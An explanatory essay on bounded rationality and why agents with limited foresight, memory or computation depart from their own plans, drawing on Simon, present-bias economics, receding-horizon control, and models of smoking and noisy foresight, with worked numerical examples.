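# Bounded rationality and the gap between what agents plan and what they later do

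## Bounded rationality, plans, and what counts as a gap

Bounded rationality is rational choice by an agent with limited information, computation, memory and attention. Herbert Simon (1916–2001), an American political scientist and economist, developed the idea in the 1940s and 1950s to challenge the account of choice then standard in economics. He won the 1978 Nobel Memorial Prize in economics for his research on how economic organisations make decisions.

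Most writing on the subject deals with single choices, such as which chess move to play or which offer to accept. But the limits can also lead an agent to plan one thing and later do another, even though its goals have stayed the same and nothing unexpected has happened. Telling such cases apart from ordinary changes of mind requires a definition of a plan and some idea of what an agent without the limits would do.

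### Simon's case against the all-calculating chooser

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), Simon set out to replace "economic man", who knows a great deal about his surroundings, has stable preferences, and can calculate which available action best satisfies them. Simon saw no evidence that people perform such calculations in choices of any complexity. His earlier book on decisions in organisations, *Administrative Behavior* (1947), had already listed three ways people fall short of this ideal, which Simonsen summarises in a lecture note on the book, *Herbert A. Simon* (1994). People's knowledge of consequences is always fragmentary, they can only imperfectly imagine how much they will value outcomes they have not yet experienced, and they think of only a few of the possible courses of action. All three limits presumably get worse the further ahead people look, which would make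 planning especially difficult.

Simon estimated that eight moves by each player from a middle-game chess position allow about $10^{24}$ legal variations. When he worked through two such positions himself, looking only for a line that led to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100. *Bounded Rationality*, a textbook chapter on decision theory, describes an offer of £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. You are able to say "181 and 457", and the answer's correctness follows from arithmetic you already accept. An ideal agent would therefore give that answer and collect the money, but almost no person could work it out in time.

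Simon's alternative starts from an aspiration level, the minimum outcome that an agent considers good enough. For example, a man selling his house regards 15,000 dollars as acceptable. Offers arrive one at a time, and he has to take or refuse each before he sees the next. He takes the first offer of at least 15,000 dollars. Simon later used the term satisficing for searching until an option meets a set standard and then taking it.

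A rule that treats offers of 16,000 and 25,000 dollars as equally "satisfactory" ignores the fact that the second is better. Simon answered this objection by pointing out that the seller never has both offers at once, so he has no need to rank them. He also argued that if each extra dollar matters less to the seller than the one before, a scale with only two values may come close enough to his real valuation.

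The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, so a search that keeps failing tends to end eventually. A more persistent agent keeps its standard and widens the search instead. The right degree of persistence could be calculated from search costs, but Simon's central argument was that the agent does not generally know those costs.

How well such a simple chooser does depends on where it lives. Simon took this up in a sequel, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956), with an organism that needs only food and wanders over a branching network of paths. Food lies at a small fraction $p$ of the branching points. From each point $d$ paths lead on, the organism sees $v$ moves ahead, and it starves after $H$ moves without a meal. Every move brings about $d^v$ new points into view, so its chance of starving before it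 reaches food is

$$(1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^v}.$$

If food lies at one point in 10,000 and ten paths lead from each point, an organism that can see three moves ahead and has reserves for a hundred moves can inspect 97,000 points. Its chance of starving is about 6 in 100,000, even though its only plan is to walk to whatever food it can see. If food is ten times scarcer, the same organism with the same habits has about a 38 in 100 chance of starving.

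Twenty years later Simon, in *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976), gave the two ideas of rationality separate names. Behaviour is substantively rational when it suits the agent's goals under the given conditions, and nothing about the agent matters except those goals. The cheapest diet that meets stated nutritional requirements at stated prices is the same diet whoever looks for it. Behaviour is procedurally rational when it comes out of appropriate deliberation, and then it matters who is deliberating and with what equipment. Simon's example was the travelling salesman, who wants the shortest round trip through a set of cities. A best tour always exists, but listing every tour to find it quickly becomes hopeless, so the useful theory is one of efficient methods for finding good tours. (Simon thought the optimum out of reach for problems of any size. Later programs have found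 it for particular sets of tens of thousands of cities, which takes something from the example and leaves the argument standing.)

People can depart from the substantive ideal on much easier problems. In one experiment that Simon described, subjects see a random sequence made up of 70% of one symbol and 30% of another, and earn a reward for each correct prediction. They would be right 70% of the time if they always predicted the more common symbol, but almost no one does this. The only exceptions Simon knew of were some expert game theorists at the RAND Corporation. Other subjects look for a pattern and predict each symbol about as often as it occurs, so they are right only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58\%$ of the time.

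A substantively rational agent could discard its plan every morning, work everything out again, and arrive at the same plan, unless several plans were equally good. A limited agent might not, because it may think of different options on Monday and on Friday, and so reach different plans even if it deliberates sensibly both times.

### What keeps conduct on course

If an agent with bounded rationality cannot count on reaching the same answer twice, something else has to keep its behaviour consistent. In *Administrative Behavior*, Simon distinguished the influences that start behaviour from those that "cause behavior to persist in a particular direction". Simonsen reports that Simon placed persistence inside the individual and left it mainly to psychology. Simon discussed external influences at greater length because other people can use them.

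Organisations use what Simon called attention-directors, stimuli that channel their members' behaviour and give them intermediate objectives to act on. Organisations also let each member form stable expectations about what the others will do. Planning works similarly. A general decision made now shapes particular decisions later, either by ruling out some possibilities or by setting the standard for judging them. Simon's example of a park foreman, which he uses to illustrate facts and values, also applies here. Each day the foreman chooses among grass-cutting, planting and road maintenance, but within a budget and a standard of tidiness that other people set beforehand.

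In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) argued that the central nervous system deals with things one after another, yet has to serve many needs in a world of unpredictable threats and opportunities. One mechanism ends work on a goal so that other goals get their turn. Another interrupts whatever is going on when something urgent comes up, and has the properties people usually ascribe to emotion. An agent with this design would probably drop tasks now and then, for example by failing to resume an errand after getting out of the way of a car.

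A settled plan can also save thinking. *Bounded Rationality* treats an intention as changing the agent's motives. Once she has decided to go to the shop, for example, going there has some extra value for her and turning back has some negative value. She need not reconsider unless she gets surprising information or her basic values change. That holds even if the original decision was a mistake. This result is slightly awkward, because it makes following a bad plan rational by adding the commitment to the agent's desires. The philosopher Michael Bratman built a theory of plans around the thinking they save.

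### The gap and its lookalikes

A plan is a set of actions an agent intends to take later. It may be incomplete, and its actions may depend on events. A plan-action gap is a difference between what the agent planned to do in a situation and what the agent does when that situation arises.

The same textbook chapter mentions someone who goes to the shop and forgets to buy soap, even though the soap was there and buying it was better by the shopper's own beliefs and desires. Suppose she planned that morning to buy soap at the corner shop on her way home, or at the supermarket if the corner shop was shut. There is a plan-action gap if the corner shop is open that evening and has soap, and she wants it as much as she did in the morning, but she buys only bread and milk.

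Small changes to the story turn it into something else:

- The corner shop is shut and she goes to the supermarket. She may not have expected to end up there, but her plan covered the case and she followed it.
- Both shops have sold out. She did everything the plan asked of her, and the world failed to provide the soap.
- During the day she has gone off bar soap and now wants shower gel. She leaves the soap on the shelf on purpose, because her taste has changed.

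Real cases are harder to sort, mostly because people leave their plans vague. Suppose the man with the house had 15,000 dollars in mind and sells in the second week for 14,000. If he meant all along to lower his price if offers were poor, he had a conditional plan and kept to it. If he meant to hold out for a month whatever the early offers were, and gave in, there is a gap. Very often he will have decided on neither. Anyone measuring gaps therefore has to get people to state their plans beforehand, and the result will depend somewhat on how much detail they give.

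### An agent that never wants to leave its plan

An agent with fixed preferences and no cognitive limits would have no gap between what it plans and what it later does. It would see the whole tree of possible choices and events, solve it exactly and without effort, remember everything, and notice each moment at which it has to act. A plan it judged best at the start would still seem best to it at every later point it reached, a property economists call dynamic consistency.

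Simon's 1955 paper has an appendix that shows how the calculation goes. Suppose the house seller knows the probability of every possible offer on every future day, and can certainly sell at some price on the last day. Simon showed that the right acceptance price for today is the amount the seller can expect to get if he refuses today and does the best he can from then on. Write $d(i)$ for the acceptance price on day $i$ and $y_{i+1}$ for the highest offer on the following day. Then

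$$d(i) = E\left[\max\left(y_{i+1},\; d(i+1)\right)\right].$$

Each day's price depends on the next day's, so the seller uses backward induction, starting with the last day and working back to the present.

A two-day example shows why the seller never wants to deviate from his plan. One buyer comes today and another tomorrow. Tomorrow's buyer will offer either $20,000 or $12,000, with equal probability. If the seller refuses that offer too, a dealer will take the house for $14,000.

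Start with tomorrow. An offer of 20,000 beats the dealer, so he should accept it. An offer of 12,000 does not, so he should refuse and sell to the dealer. Waiting until tomorrow is therefore worth

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 14{,}000 = 17{,}000,$$

and today he should accept anything above 17,000 and refuse anything below it.

Say today's offer is 16,000. He refuses, and tomorrow's buyer offers 12,000. He may well be sorry about the 16,000, but it has gone, and the best thing left is the dealer, exactly as he planned. Suppose that accepting the 12,000 were somehow really better by his own lights. Then a plan with that action in it would have been worth more from the start, because this case has a probability of one half and its value enters the sum above with that weight. So the original plan would not have been the best one, and by assumption it was. The argument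 works for a tree of any size, at any point the agent has some chance of reaching, provided that he ranks the final outcomes tomorrow as he ranks them today. (It also assumes that he weighs outcomes by their probabilities, as expected-utility theory has him do. Some other ways of handling risk break it.)

Simon commented that this calculation needs virtually complete information about the offers on all later days. A seller content with what Simon called "a more bumbling kind of rationality" starts with a high price and adjusts it as offers come in.

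Each kind of limit removes one of the benchmark's assumptions. With limited foresight, for example, the seller knows about the dealer but plans only as far as the last buyer, as though an unsold house were worth nothing. He therefore plans to accept whatever tomorrow's buyer offers, and he values waiting at $\tfrac{1}{2} \times 20{,}000 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 12{,}000 = 16{,}000$. Tomorrow the offer is 12,000. He now looks one step further, sees that the dealer would pay 14,000, and refuses. His tastes have not changed and he has received no unexpected information, but he departs from his plan and is 2,000 dollars better off for it. A gap between plan and action therefore need not involve a mistake at the moment of action. Here the mistake, if it was one, was in the earlier planning.

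The assumption that an agent can do all the necessary computation fails when the decision tree gets large. *Bounded Rationality* counts $100^{10}$ possible histories for an agent that looks ten steps ahead in a world with just 100 states. Designers of artificial agents commonly let them ignore the distant future and consider only the next few states, so the seller who stops at the last buyer is using a common simplification.

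Forgetting is a simpler failure. A seller who plans to refuse the 12,000 and then forgets about the dealer will take it. An ideal reasoner who learns by the standard rule of probability theory would never forget anything it was once certain of. Memory can also fail in odder ways, as in the puzzle of the absent-minded driver, who cannot tell whether he has already passed an exit. A seller who remembers the dealer may still miss closing time because he is busy with something else, which is a failure to notice when to act.

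The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Resource Bounded Agents* collects some measurements of how tight these limits are in people. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated that short-term memory holds about seven items, and later work suggests it may hold as few as four. Viewers can keep track of about five of ten identical objects. These measurements don't show how often people abandon their plans, but they make it unsurprising that people forget an intention while doing something else.

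### Present bias

The benchmark also assumes fixed preferences, and the best-known explanation of broken plans drops only that assumption. In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), the economist Robert Strotz studied an agent that calculates without error and values future rewards less the further away they are. He found that such an agent will generally want to depart from its best plan unless it discounts at a constant rate. At a constant rate, each day of delay multiplies a reward's value by the same factor, so two rewards a day apart keep the same relative value as they approach. If the agent discounts by delay in any other way, their relative value changes, and the agent's ranking of them can reverse.

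Present bias is the most familiar case. The agent gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, so its preferences reverse as a choice comes near. Suppose someone counts everything that happens today in full and everything later at half. Filling in a tax form costs her 6 units of effort on the day she does it and brings a refund worth 10 the day after. On Monday, doing the form on Tuesday looks worthwhile:

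$$-\tfrac{1}{2} \times 6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = +2.$$

On Tuesday the effort is immediate but the refund is still delayed, so the sum becomes $-6 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times 10 = -1$, and she doesn't fill out the form. She hasn't forgotten or miscalculated anything. Like the shopper who stopped liking bar soap, she has changed her preference, but anyone who knew her weights could have predicted the change and when it would happen.

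Whether she predicts it herself makes a large difference. A naive planner assumes it will later choose what it now wants itself to choose. If she is naive, she plans on Monday to do the form on Tuesday, then plans on Tuesday to do it on Wednesday, and the form may never get done. A sophisticated planner correctly predicts its later choices and plans around them. If she is sophisticated, she knows on Monday that Tuesday's sum will be −1, so she might promise a friend a payment worth 2 units, due immediately if she has not finished the form by Tuesday evening. On Tuesday she does the form because −1 is better than −2. If no such device is available, she does not plan to do the form on Tuesday. In both cases the sophisticated planner does what she planned, though the form does not always get done.

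The terms "naive" and "sophisticated" also apply to agents with no present bias. A shopper who wrongly expects to remember the soap is naive about her memory. If she is sophisticated, she knows that she forgets things and puts the empty soap box in her bag as a reminder. Behaviour alone may not reveal which problem an agent has, because imprecise foresight of later rewards can produce behaviour that looks just like impatience. This is known as as-if discounting.

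### Error and the best an agent can do

People use "bounded rationality" in two senses and sometimes switch between them without noticing. It can describe human error, the ways in which people's choices fall short of the ideal, or it can name a standard, the best that an agent with given limits can do. The seller who stops planning at the last buyer falls short of the ideal, but he may still be doing the best he can within his limits.

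Some philosophers doubt that a standard of rationality should take agents' limits into account at all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares their view to physics, where introductory models leave out friction. They work out what an ideal agent would do, then judge real agents by how close they come. But physicists later put the friction back in, whereas philosophers often treat the ideal as the final word. Another objection is the old principle that "ought" implies "can". It seems odd to call people irrational for not finishing a task that they could never finish. The philosopher Christopher Cherniak pointed out in 1986 that even 140 independent beliefs are far too many for anyone to check fully for consistency, and that a very fast supercomputer would need 20 billion years. The Encyclopedia describes this task as checking 1.4 tredecillion pairs of beliefs, but 140 beliefs make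 only 9,730 pairs. The larger number is $2^{140}$, the number of ways in which the beliefs could be true or false together.

In *Resource Rationality*, Icard (2023) evaluates an agent by asking whether "this way of proceeding is the best they can do", given what it would mean for things to go well for the agent and the constraints on its capacities. The answer is often a matter of mathematics.

Earlier writers had given this idea precise forms. The British statistician I. J. Good used "type II rationality" for maximising expected utility with the cost of the thinking itself included. That raises an awkward problem, because deciding how much to think also takes thought, and so does deciding how long to spend on that. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), avoided the regress by judging programs instead of individual decisions.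 Take a machine $M$, the set $L_M$ of all programs that can run on it, and a class of environments $E$. A program is bounded optimal if it does at least as well on average in those environments as any other program the machine could run:

$$l^{*} = \arg\max_{l \in L_M} V(l, M, E).$$

The agent only has to run its program, not work out that the program is the best one. But the standard is hard to apply, because a designer, a theorist, or perhaps natural selection has to search the set of programs, and nobody knows exactly what that set contains for a human being.

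By this standard, a gap between plan and action can be acceptable. The seller whose planning stops at the last buyer loses money only if today's offer is between 16,000 and 17,000 dollars, because he then accepts it when he should have waited. He never loses more than 1,000 dollars this way. With two buyers and one dealer, looking a step further takes so little effort that he has no excuse for not doing it. In a larger sale, the extra step might take more than 1,000 dollars' worth of his time. The best program he could run would then leave that step out of the planning, and he would occasionally turn down the last buyer after intending to accept.

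## Limited foresight

The house seller who planned only as far as the last buyer broke his plan once and came out 2,000 dollars ahead. With other numbers, an agent with the same limited foresight can break its plan day after day and lose something each time, without any change in what it wants.

### A prize worth more tomorrow

Suppose an agent can take a prize on one of four days. The prize is worth 5 on day 1, 6 on day 2, 7 on day 3 and 8 on day 4. For each day the agent waits, it loses 3 two days later. The agent wants the largest total it can get, but it sees only today and tomorrow, and it doesn't learn from these losses.

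On day 1, the agent can take a prize worth 5 now or 6 tomorrow. The penalty for waiting doesn't come until day 3, too far ahead for the agent to see, so it waits and plans to take the prize on day 2.

On day 2 the agent can see day 3, with a prize of 7 and a bill of 3. That bill is for waiting on day 1 and is due whatever the agent does now, so it doesn't affect the decision. The bill for waiting again will come on day 4, which the agent cannot yet see. It therefore drops its plan and decides to take the 7 on day 3. On day 3 it changes its plan again and waits for the 8. On day 4 there is nothing left to wait for, so it takes the prize. The bills for its three days of waiting total 9, so it ends with 8 − 9 = −1.

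A planner who sees everything compares totals of 5, 3, 1 and −1 and takes 5 on day 1.

The 7 was there from the beginning, and an agent without the limit would have counted it on day 1. Nothing happened between day 1 and day 2 to reveal it, so the agent was not responding to new information. It had only got one day closer to the 7. The example does assume that the agent learns nothing. By day 3 it has its first bill, and if it connected that bill with the waiting, it would take the 7 and end with 1.

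One more day of foresight would have prevented the problem. On day 1, an agent that sees three days counts the first bill but not the second. It values taking the prize at 5 for day 1, 3 for day 2 and 4 for day 3, so it takes the prize on day 1. That is the right choice, even though the agent overvalues taking the prize on day 3 and cannot see day 4.

### Sliding windows and fixed end dates

The agent's two-day view is a sliding horizon, a planning window of fixed length that moves forward with the agent. Suppose instead that the agent always counts everything up to the end of day 2 and nothing after that. On day 1 it still plans to take the 6 on day 2. On day 2 the 7 doesn't count, so the agent keeps to its plan, even though the plan is poor, and ends with 6 − 3 = 3.

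In general, planning over a sliding horizon is dynamically inconsistent, while planning to a fixed end date is not. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) give their artificial agents a fixed lifetime for this reason. They call a change of mind without new information "an artifact of bad planning", since the agent has wrongly anticipated its own actions.

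Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out exactly which agents are safe. Write $d_t^k$ for the weight that an agent at time $k$ gives to a reward at time $t$. The agent keeps its plans in every possible environment if, and only if, its weights at each later time are a rescaling of its first ones:

$$d_t^k = c_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k,$$

where $c_k$ is a positive number. The agent may come to care more or less about the future as a whole, but the exchange rate between any two later dates has to stay the same. If it shifts, the agent's ranking of some pair of rewards will reverse, as Strotz found for discounting by delay.

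With the two-day window, the weights on days 2 and 3 are 1 and 0 on day 1, but 1 and 1 on day 2. No rescaling turns the first pair into the second. With the fixed end date they are 1 and 0 on both days. (The mathematics is the same whether the agent cannot see day 3 or does not care about it. That difference matters for what would help the agent.)

When there is no last day, an agent with a sliding horizon can put off a reward forever. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that can collect a reward once, worth 1/2 on the first step, 2/3 on the second, 3/4 on the third and so on. If the agent counts only the present step and the next, it always plans to collect on the next step and never collects. If it instead multiplies a reward's value by 0.9 for each step of delay, it plans from the start to collect 3/4 on the third step, and does so.

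Lattimore and Hutter think game-playing programs that search to a fixed depth rarely run into serious trouble, because few games reward delay in this way. They also prove that if an agent's weights on future rewards are nearly consistent, it can lose only a little by changing its plans later, as judged by its first set of weights. Cutting off a consistent set of weights at a great enough depth therefore does little harm. If each step multiplies the weight by 0.9, rewards fifty or more steps away carry about half a per cent of the total weight.

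An agent that sticks to its plans may still not look far enough ahead. Discounting at a constant rate makes distant rewards negligible. As Hutter pointed out in *General Discounting versus Average Reward*, for every horizon there is a task that requires a longer one.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017), in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation*, counted how often a simulated agent broke its plans. The agent could take a reward of 4 at any step, or go without for several steps and then get 1,000. At each step they recorded its plan and then checked whether its next action matched. They found no mismatches at any constant discount rate. They also tried hyperbolic discounting, in which the weight given to a reward falls steeply with delay at first and then more slowly. At one setting, the agent planned at every step to take the 4 now and start on the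 long route next time. It broke its plan 200 times in a run of 200 steps and collected 792, when it could have had 33,000.

The count of zero depends on which part of the plan one checks. The search looked ten steps ahead, which was sometimes too short to show a second reward of 1,000. The agent then planned to collect the first 1,000 and settle for small rewards afterwards, which it never did. Lamont and colleagues compared only the next action because the far end of a plan is often unrepresentative when the search stops there. That is sensible if the aim is to study discounting, but under a definition that covers every step of a plan, those mismatches would also be gaps, caused by limited foresight.

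### Controllers that replan at every step

Some systems, such as a chemical plant that runs indefinitely, have no fixed end date to plan toward. For these systems, engineers commonly use receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control, which spread through the chemical industry in the 1970s. *Nominal Model Predictive Control* (Grüne, 2013) describes the basic loop, in which the controller measures the present state, computes the best sequence of $N$ actions from there, carries out only the first, and starts again from the new state. Grüne assumes that the model's errors are negligible, but even then the path the controller follows can differ from the one it predicted.

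A controller has to lower a temperature that is 8 degrees too high. The penalty for each hour is the square of the deviation at the start of the hour, plus the square of the change the controller makes during it. The controller minimises the total penalty over the next two hours only. A change in the second hour would not reduce the penalty until the third, so the controller never plans one. For the first hour it chooses $u = -4$, the change that minimises $u^2 + (8+u)^2$. It therefore plans to lower the temperature by 4 degrees and then leave it alone.

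An hour later the temperature is 4 degrees too high, as predicted. The controller computes again and lowers it by 2 degrees. The predicted deviations were 8, 4, 4, and the actual ones are 8, 4, 2, 1 and so on. The controller departs from its plan every hour, which improves the result because the plan would have left the room 4 degrees too warm. Its total cost is 106.7, about 3% more than the lowest possible cost of 103.6. If the controller counts three hours, the excess falls below 0.1%, although the predicted and actual paths still differ.

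Real systems can do much worse than this, so engineers want a guarantee, which a long enough window can provide. Suppose the predicted cost over the window falls at each step by at least a fraction $q$ of that step's cost. Grüne shows that the total cost is then at most $1/q$ times the best possible, and that under suitable conditions $q$ approaches 1 as the window gets longer. In the temperature example, $q$ is 0.9 for the two-hour window, so the total cost is at most about 11% above the best possible. But *Stability and Performance Guarantees for MPC Algorithms without Terminal Constraints* (2011) identifies the window's length as the main source of the computing burden.

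The other remedy is to add a penalty based on the state in which the planning window ends. If the two-hour controller adds 1.618 times the square of the final deviation, which is exactly the penalty it will incur over the remaining hours, it plans the best path and follows it, so the gap disappears. Likewise, if the agent with the prize subtracts 3 for each bill still to come, it compares 5 with 6 − 3 on day 1 and takes the 5.

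Engineers usually don't know the right penalty for the final state of a plan, so they use a high estimate and often require the predicted path to end in a region where they know how to keep the system under control. *Model Predictive Control for Constrained Linear Positive Systems on Graphs* (2026) reports that this requirement generally shrinks the set of starting states from which the controller works. *On the recursive feasibility and stability of MPC without terminal constraints* (Perez, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) avoids designing a final penalty by giving extra weight to the last stretch of the window. A heavier weight enlarges the region from which they can prove that the system settles at its target, and they also bound the loss in performance.

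### Smoking today and stopping tomorrow

The agent with the prize is wrong about its own next move on each of the first two days. In 1995 the economist Philippe Jehiel proposed a different kind of short-sighted agent, which has learned from experience what it will do within its window but has no idea what happens beyond it. If such an agent has the prize and a two-day window, it knows that on day 3 it would wait for the 8. On day 2, therefore, waiting would bring it nothing in the two days it can see, so it takes the 6. On day 1 it knows it will take the 6 the next day, prefers that to 5 today, and waits. It ends with 6, as it planned.

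Jehiel and Lilico (2010), in *Smoking today and stopping tomorrow*, used this idea to explain why people take up smoking when young and give it up later. An earlier version of the model appears in a doctoral thesis, Lilico's *Limited Foresight* (2003), in a chapter the two wrote together. In each period a person smokes or does not, and how good that feels depends on the last two periods:

| This period | Smoked in neither | Smoked last period only | Smoked the period before last only | Smoked in both |
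|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smokes | 0 | 11 | 8 | 9 |
| Does not smoke | 10 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The first cigarette is horrible, smoking is most enjoyable soon afterwards, and quitting hurts. A patient person with unlimited foresight would never smoke, because never smoking gives a payoff of 10 in every period and smoking regularly gives only 9.

A person who sees two periods may well smoke. If a non-smoker expects to smoke next period, starting now brings 0 + 11 = 11 and waiting brings 10 + 0 = 10, so he starts. Once he is a regular smoker, continuing brings 9 + 9 = 18 and skipping a period brings 0 + 8 = 8, so he keeps smoking, as he expected.

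Someone who looks three periods ahead can correctly expect never to smoke. A regular smoker who expects to abstain from the next period on gets 0 + 4 + 10 = 14 if he stops now and 9 + 0 + 4 = 13 if he smokes for one more period. Jehiel and Lilico show that smoking in every situation is no longer stable once the window is this long. They interpret the longer window as people seeing further as they get older, while their tastes, their information about health and the payoffs stay the same.

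The result is weaker than it looks because the analysis compares only two plans, always smoking and always abstaining, regardless of past behavior. With these payoffs and a three-period window, a plan to abstain after two periods without smoking and smoke otherwise passes the same test. A regular smoker who expects to carry on gets 27 by smoking and only 0 + 8 + 11 = 19 by skipping a period, so he carries on. The longer view makes it possible for him to quit, but only if he also expects to stay off cigarettes. If he compares quitting for good with smoking for good, quitting loses him a total of 14 in the first two periods and gains him 1 in each period after that, so he would have to see more than 16 periods ahead before quitting looked better.

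Agents in this model never break their plans. The young smoker correctly predicts what he will do within his window and has no plan for anything later, so he does not contradict himself when he stops. Lilico contrasts this with what he calls the naive concept, in which the agent treats the end of its window as the end of the problem, as the agent with the prize did at first. Which concept fits people better presumably depends on how often they have faced the same choice. Someone who has tried to quit five times has had a chance to learn what he does in the second week, while someone choosing a pension has had no similar chance to learn.

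### Seeing the future through noise

In *Myopia and Discounting*, Gabaix and Laibson (2022) assume that people foresee events less clearly the further away they are. This is less crude than assuming a fixed horizon beyond which people foresee nothing. The agent in their model is perfectly patient, so it cares about a reward in ten years as much as about the same reward today. To decide, it has to imagine what each reward will be worth.

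Say a reward $t$ periods away is really worth $u$. The agent simulates it mentally and gets a signal $s$, which is right on average but contains noise with variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t$. The agent also knows what rewards of this kind are usually worth, with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma_u^2$. If both distributions are normal, Bayes' rule weights each piece of information by the inverse of its variance:

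$$\text{estimate} = \frac{\dfrac{s}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t} + \dfrac{\mu}{\sigma_u^2}}{\dfrac{1}{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 t} + \dfrac{1}{\sigma_u^2}} = \mu + \frac{s-\mu}{1+\alpha t}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\sigma_\varepsilon^2}{\sigma_u^2}.$$

The further away the reward is, the more the agent falls back on what is usual. If the usual value is zero, the average estimate is the true value multiplied by

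$$D(t) = \frac{1}{1+\alpha t}.$$

This is the formula for hyperbolic discounting, which economists usually take to describe impatience. Here it describes a perfectly patient agent who acts as if discounting the future. In Gabaix and Laibson's example, hitting a pothole would lower a driver's utility by 4 and swerving would lower it by 2. From a distance the pothole is hard to make out and most potholes are minor, so on average drivers expect to lose only 1.3 by hitting it, and they keep going. They do so because they can't see the pothole clearly, not because they care less about a bump in the future.

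A planning window with a sharp cutoff is the extreme case of noisy foresight, with no noise inside the window and unlimited noise beyond it. The agent with the prize assumed that the bills hidden beyond its window had their usual value, which it took to be zero. When engineers assign a value to the end of the window, they are in effect making a better guess about what lies beyond it.

This blurring also produces reversals. Let $\alpha$ be 0.1 and the usual value 0. One reward is worth 10 and comes at time 20, and another is worth 12 and comes at time 25. The agent can have only one. At time 0 it values them on average at

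$$\frac{10}{1+2} = 3.33 \quad \text{and} \quad \frac{12}{1+2.5} = 3.43,$$

so it plans to take the later one. At time 20 the first reward is immediate and the second is five periods away, so the values are 10 and $12/1.5 = 8$. The agent takes the earlier reward.

These are averages, and individual agents get different signals. Gabaix and Laibson write that all agents would choose the earlier reward once it is immediate, but under their formula for choice only a majority would, since some agents will overestimate the later reward. Suppose rewards of this kind have a standard deviation of 10 and each new simulation refines the one before. Then about 51% of agents plan on the later reward and about 66% end up taking the earlier one. About 29% switch from later to earlier, and 12% switch the other way. Present bias in its simple form produces switches only towards the immediate reward, so counting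 the switches in each direction might help distinguish it from limited foresight.

### Poor foresight and weak self-control

Gabaix and Laibson argue that their agents reverse their plans but don't want to commit themselves in advance. At time 0 the average agent values the later reward at 3.43, so it expects to get only that much by committing to it. If the agent waits until time 20 to choose, it will know exactly what the earlier reward is worth and have a clearer idea of the later one, and it can then take whichever looks better. With the same standard deviation of 10, that option is worth about 7.5 to the agent. An observer who knows that the rewards are really worth 10 and 12 might want to restrict the agent's choice, but the agent would have to be paid to agree.

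Weak self-control differs from limited foresight. Schelling (1980) describes people who behave as if they had two selves, one who wants clean lungs and a long life and another who adores tobacco. The second self may already know what smoking does to the lungs, so a clearer picture of the future would not change its mind. The first self therefore has reason to keep cigarettes out of the house.

Schelling's other example is harder to classify. As a boy he tried to toughen himself against the cold by sleeping with one blanket too few. He woke up freezing and resolved to put the blanket back the next night, but by bedtime he was warm again and left it off. Perhaps, as Schelling suggests, there were two boys with different aims. Or perhaps a warm boy cannot properly imagine being cold, which would be poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to cover such mistakes by letting agents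 predict how something will feel later from how it feels now.

If poor foresight fully explained the gap between plans and actions, nobody would pay to give up an option. Some people do accept limits on their options, but in the experiments that Gabaix and Laibson cite, most subjects showed only a weak taste for commitment and little or no willingness to pay for it. Outside the laboratory, few people use personal trainers or apps that block websites. Mortgages force people to save, but only as a by-product of borrowing.

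Low demand does not settle the matter. A present-biased person who naively expects to behave well later has no reason to pay for commitment either, and Gabaix and Laibson acknowledge that their model shares this prediction with naive present bias. Nor does paying for commitment prove weak self-control. Their agents are content to leave choices open because their guesses are right on average. The agent with the prize makes the same mistake in the same direction every day. If it noticed this, it might well pay to have someone hand it the 5 on day 1, even though its goals never conflict. (It would do better to start counting the bills, which is free.)

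A more telling test is to improve people's view of the future and see whether they choose differently. Gabaix and Laibson collect much evidence of this kind. Monkeys discounted rewards by 10% per second in an abstract computer task, but very little when the same delays came up in a foraging task. Adults given an extra hour to think about how to divide up some work chose more patiently. When Liebman and Luttmer taught older workers how delaying retirement raises their Social Security payments, the share still working a year later rose by four percentage points. None of these studies compared people's plans with what they later did, so they support the account of impatience more directly than the account of broken plans. But they suggest that at least some apparent impatience is ignorance, which information can reduce.

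Smokers seem to have both problems. In *Is Addiction “Rational”?*, Gruber and Köszegi found that smokers respond to tax increases that have been passed but have not yet taken effect, so they do look ahead to some extent. But Gruber and Köszegi also see strong evidence that smokers underestimate how hard quitting will be and look for devices to help them control themselves. Underestimating the difficulty could be a failure of foresight, but looking for self-control devices is hard to explain in a model where people never want fewer options. *Smoking Cessation* builds a rival model on time-inconsistent preferences, in which smokers procrastinate and keep raising the age at which they plan to quit. These smokers show a full gap between plan and action, which Jehiel and Lilico's smokers cannot show because they make no plans beyond their window.

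## Planning with a limited budget of time and computation

A longer planning window would have prevented most of the broken plans in the previous section, but looking further ahead takes more computation. An agent whose window covers the whole problem may still lack the time to solve it. It then has to act on what it has worked out so far, and it may reach a different answer when it returns to the problem.

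### Thinking while the clock runs

*How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* (Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues, 1997) introduces a planner that accounts for the time its own thinking takes. It uses the example of a student in an exam who spends time deciding which problems to attempt, leaving less time for writing. She solves one problem completely in her head, but time runs out before she can write it down.

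In the main example, taken from melodrama, a villain has tied Nell to a railway track, and a train will reach her in 50 time steps. Dudley, who wants to save her, is 30 paces away. He has never rescued anyone before, so he has to work out a plan, and each step of reasoning takes as long as a pace. At every step he estimates how long it will take to finish planning and carry out the actions he has thought of so far. If the current time plus this estimate exceeds the deadline, he sets the plan aside.

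At step 2 his plan is only to pull Nell off the track, which he estimates will take 2 more steps. At step 3 he has realised that he must untie her first, and the estimate is 7. At step 4 he knows he has to run to the track but hasn't yet worked out how long that takes, so the estimate is 9. At step 5 he includes the 30 paces, and the estimate rises to 38. The rescue would then end at step 43, still within the deadline. He starts running at step 6 and finishes at step 42.

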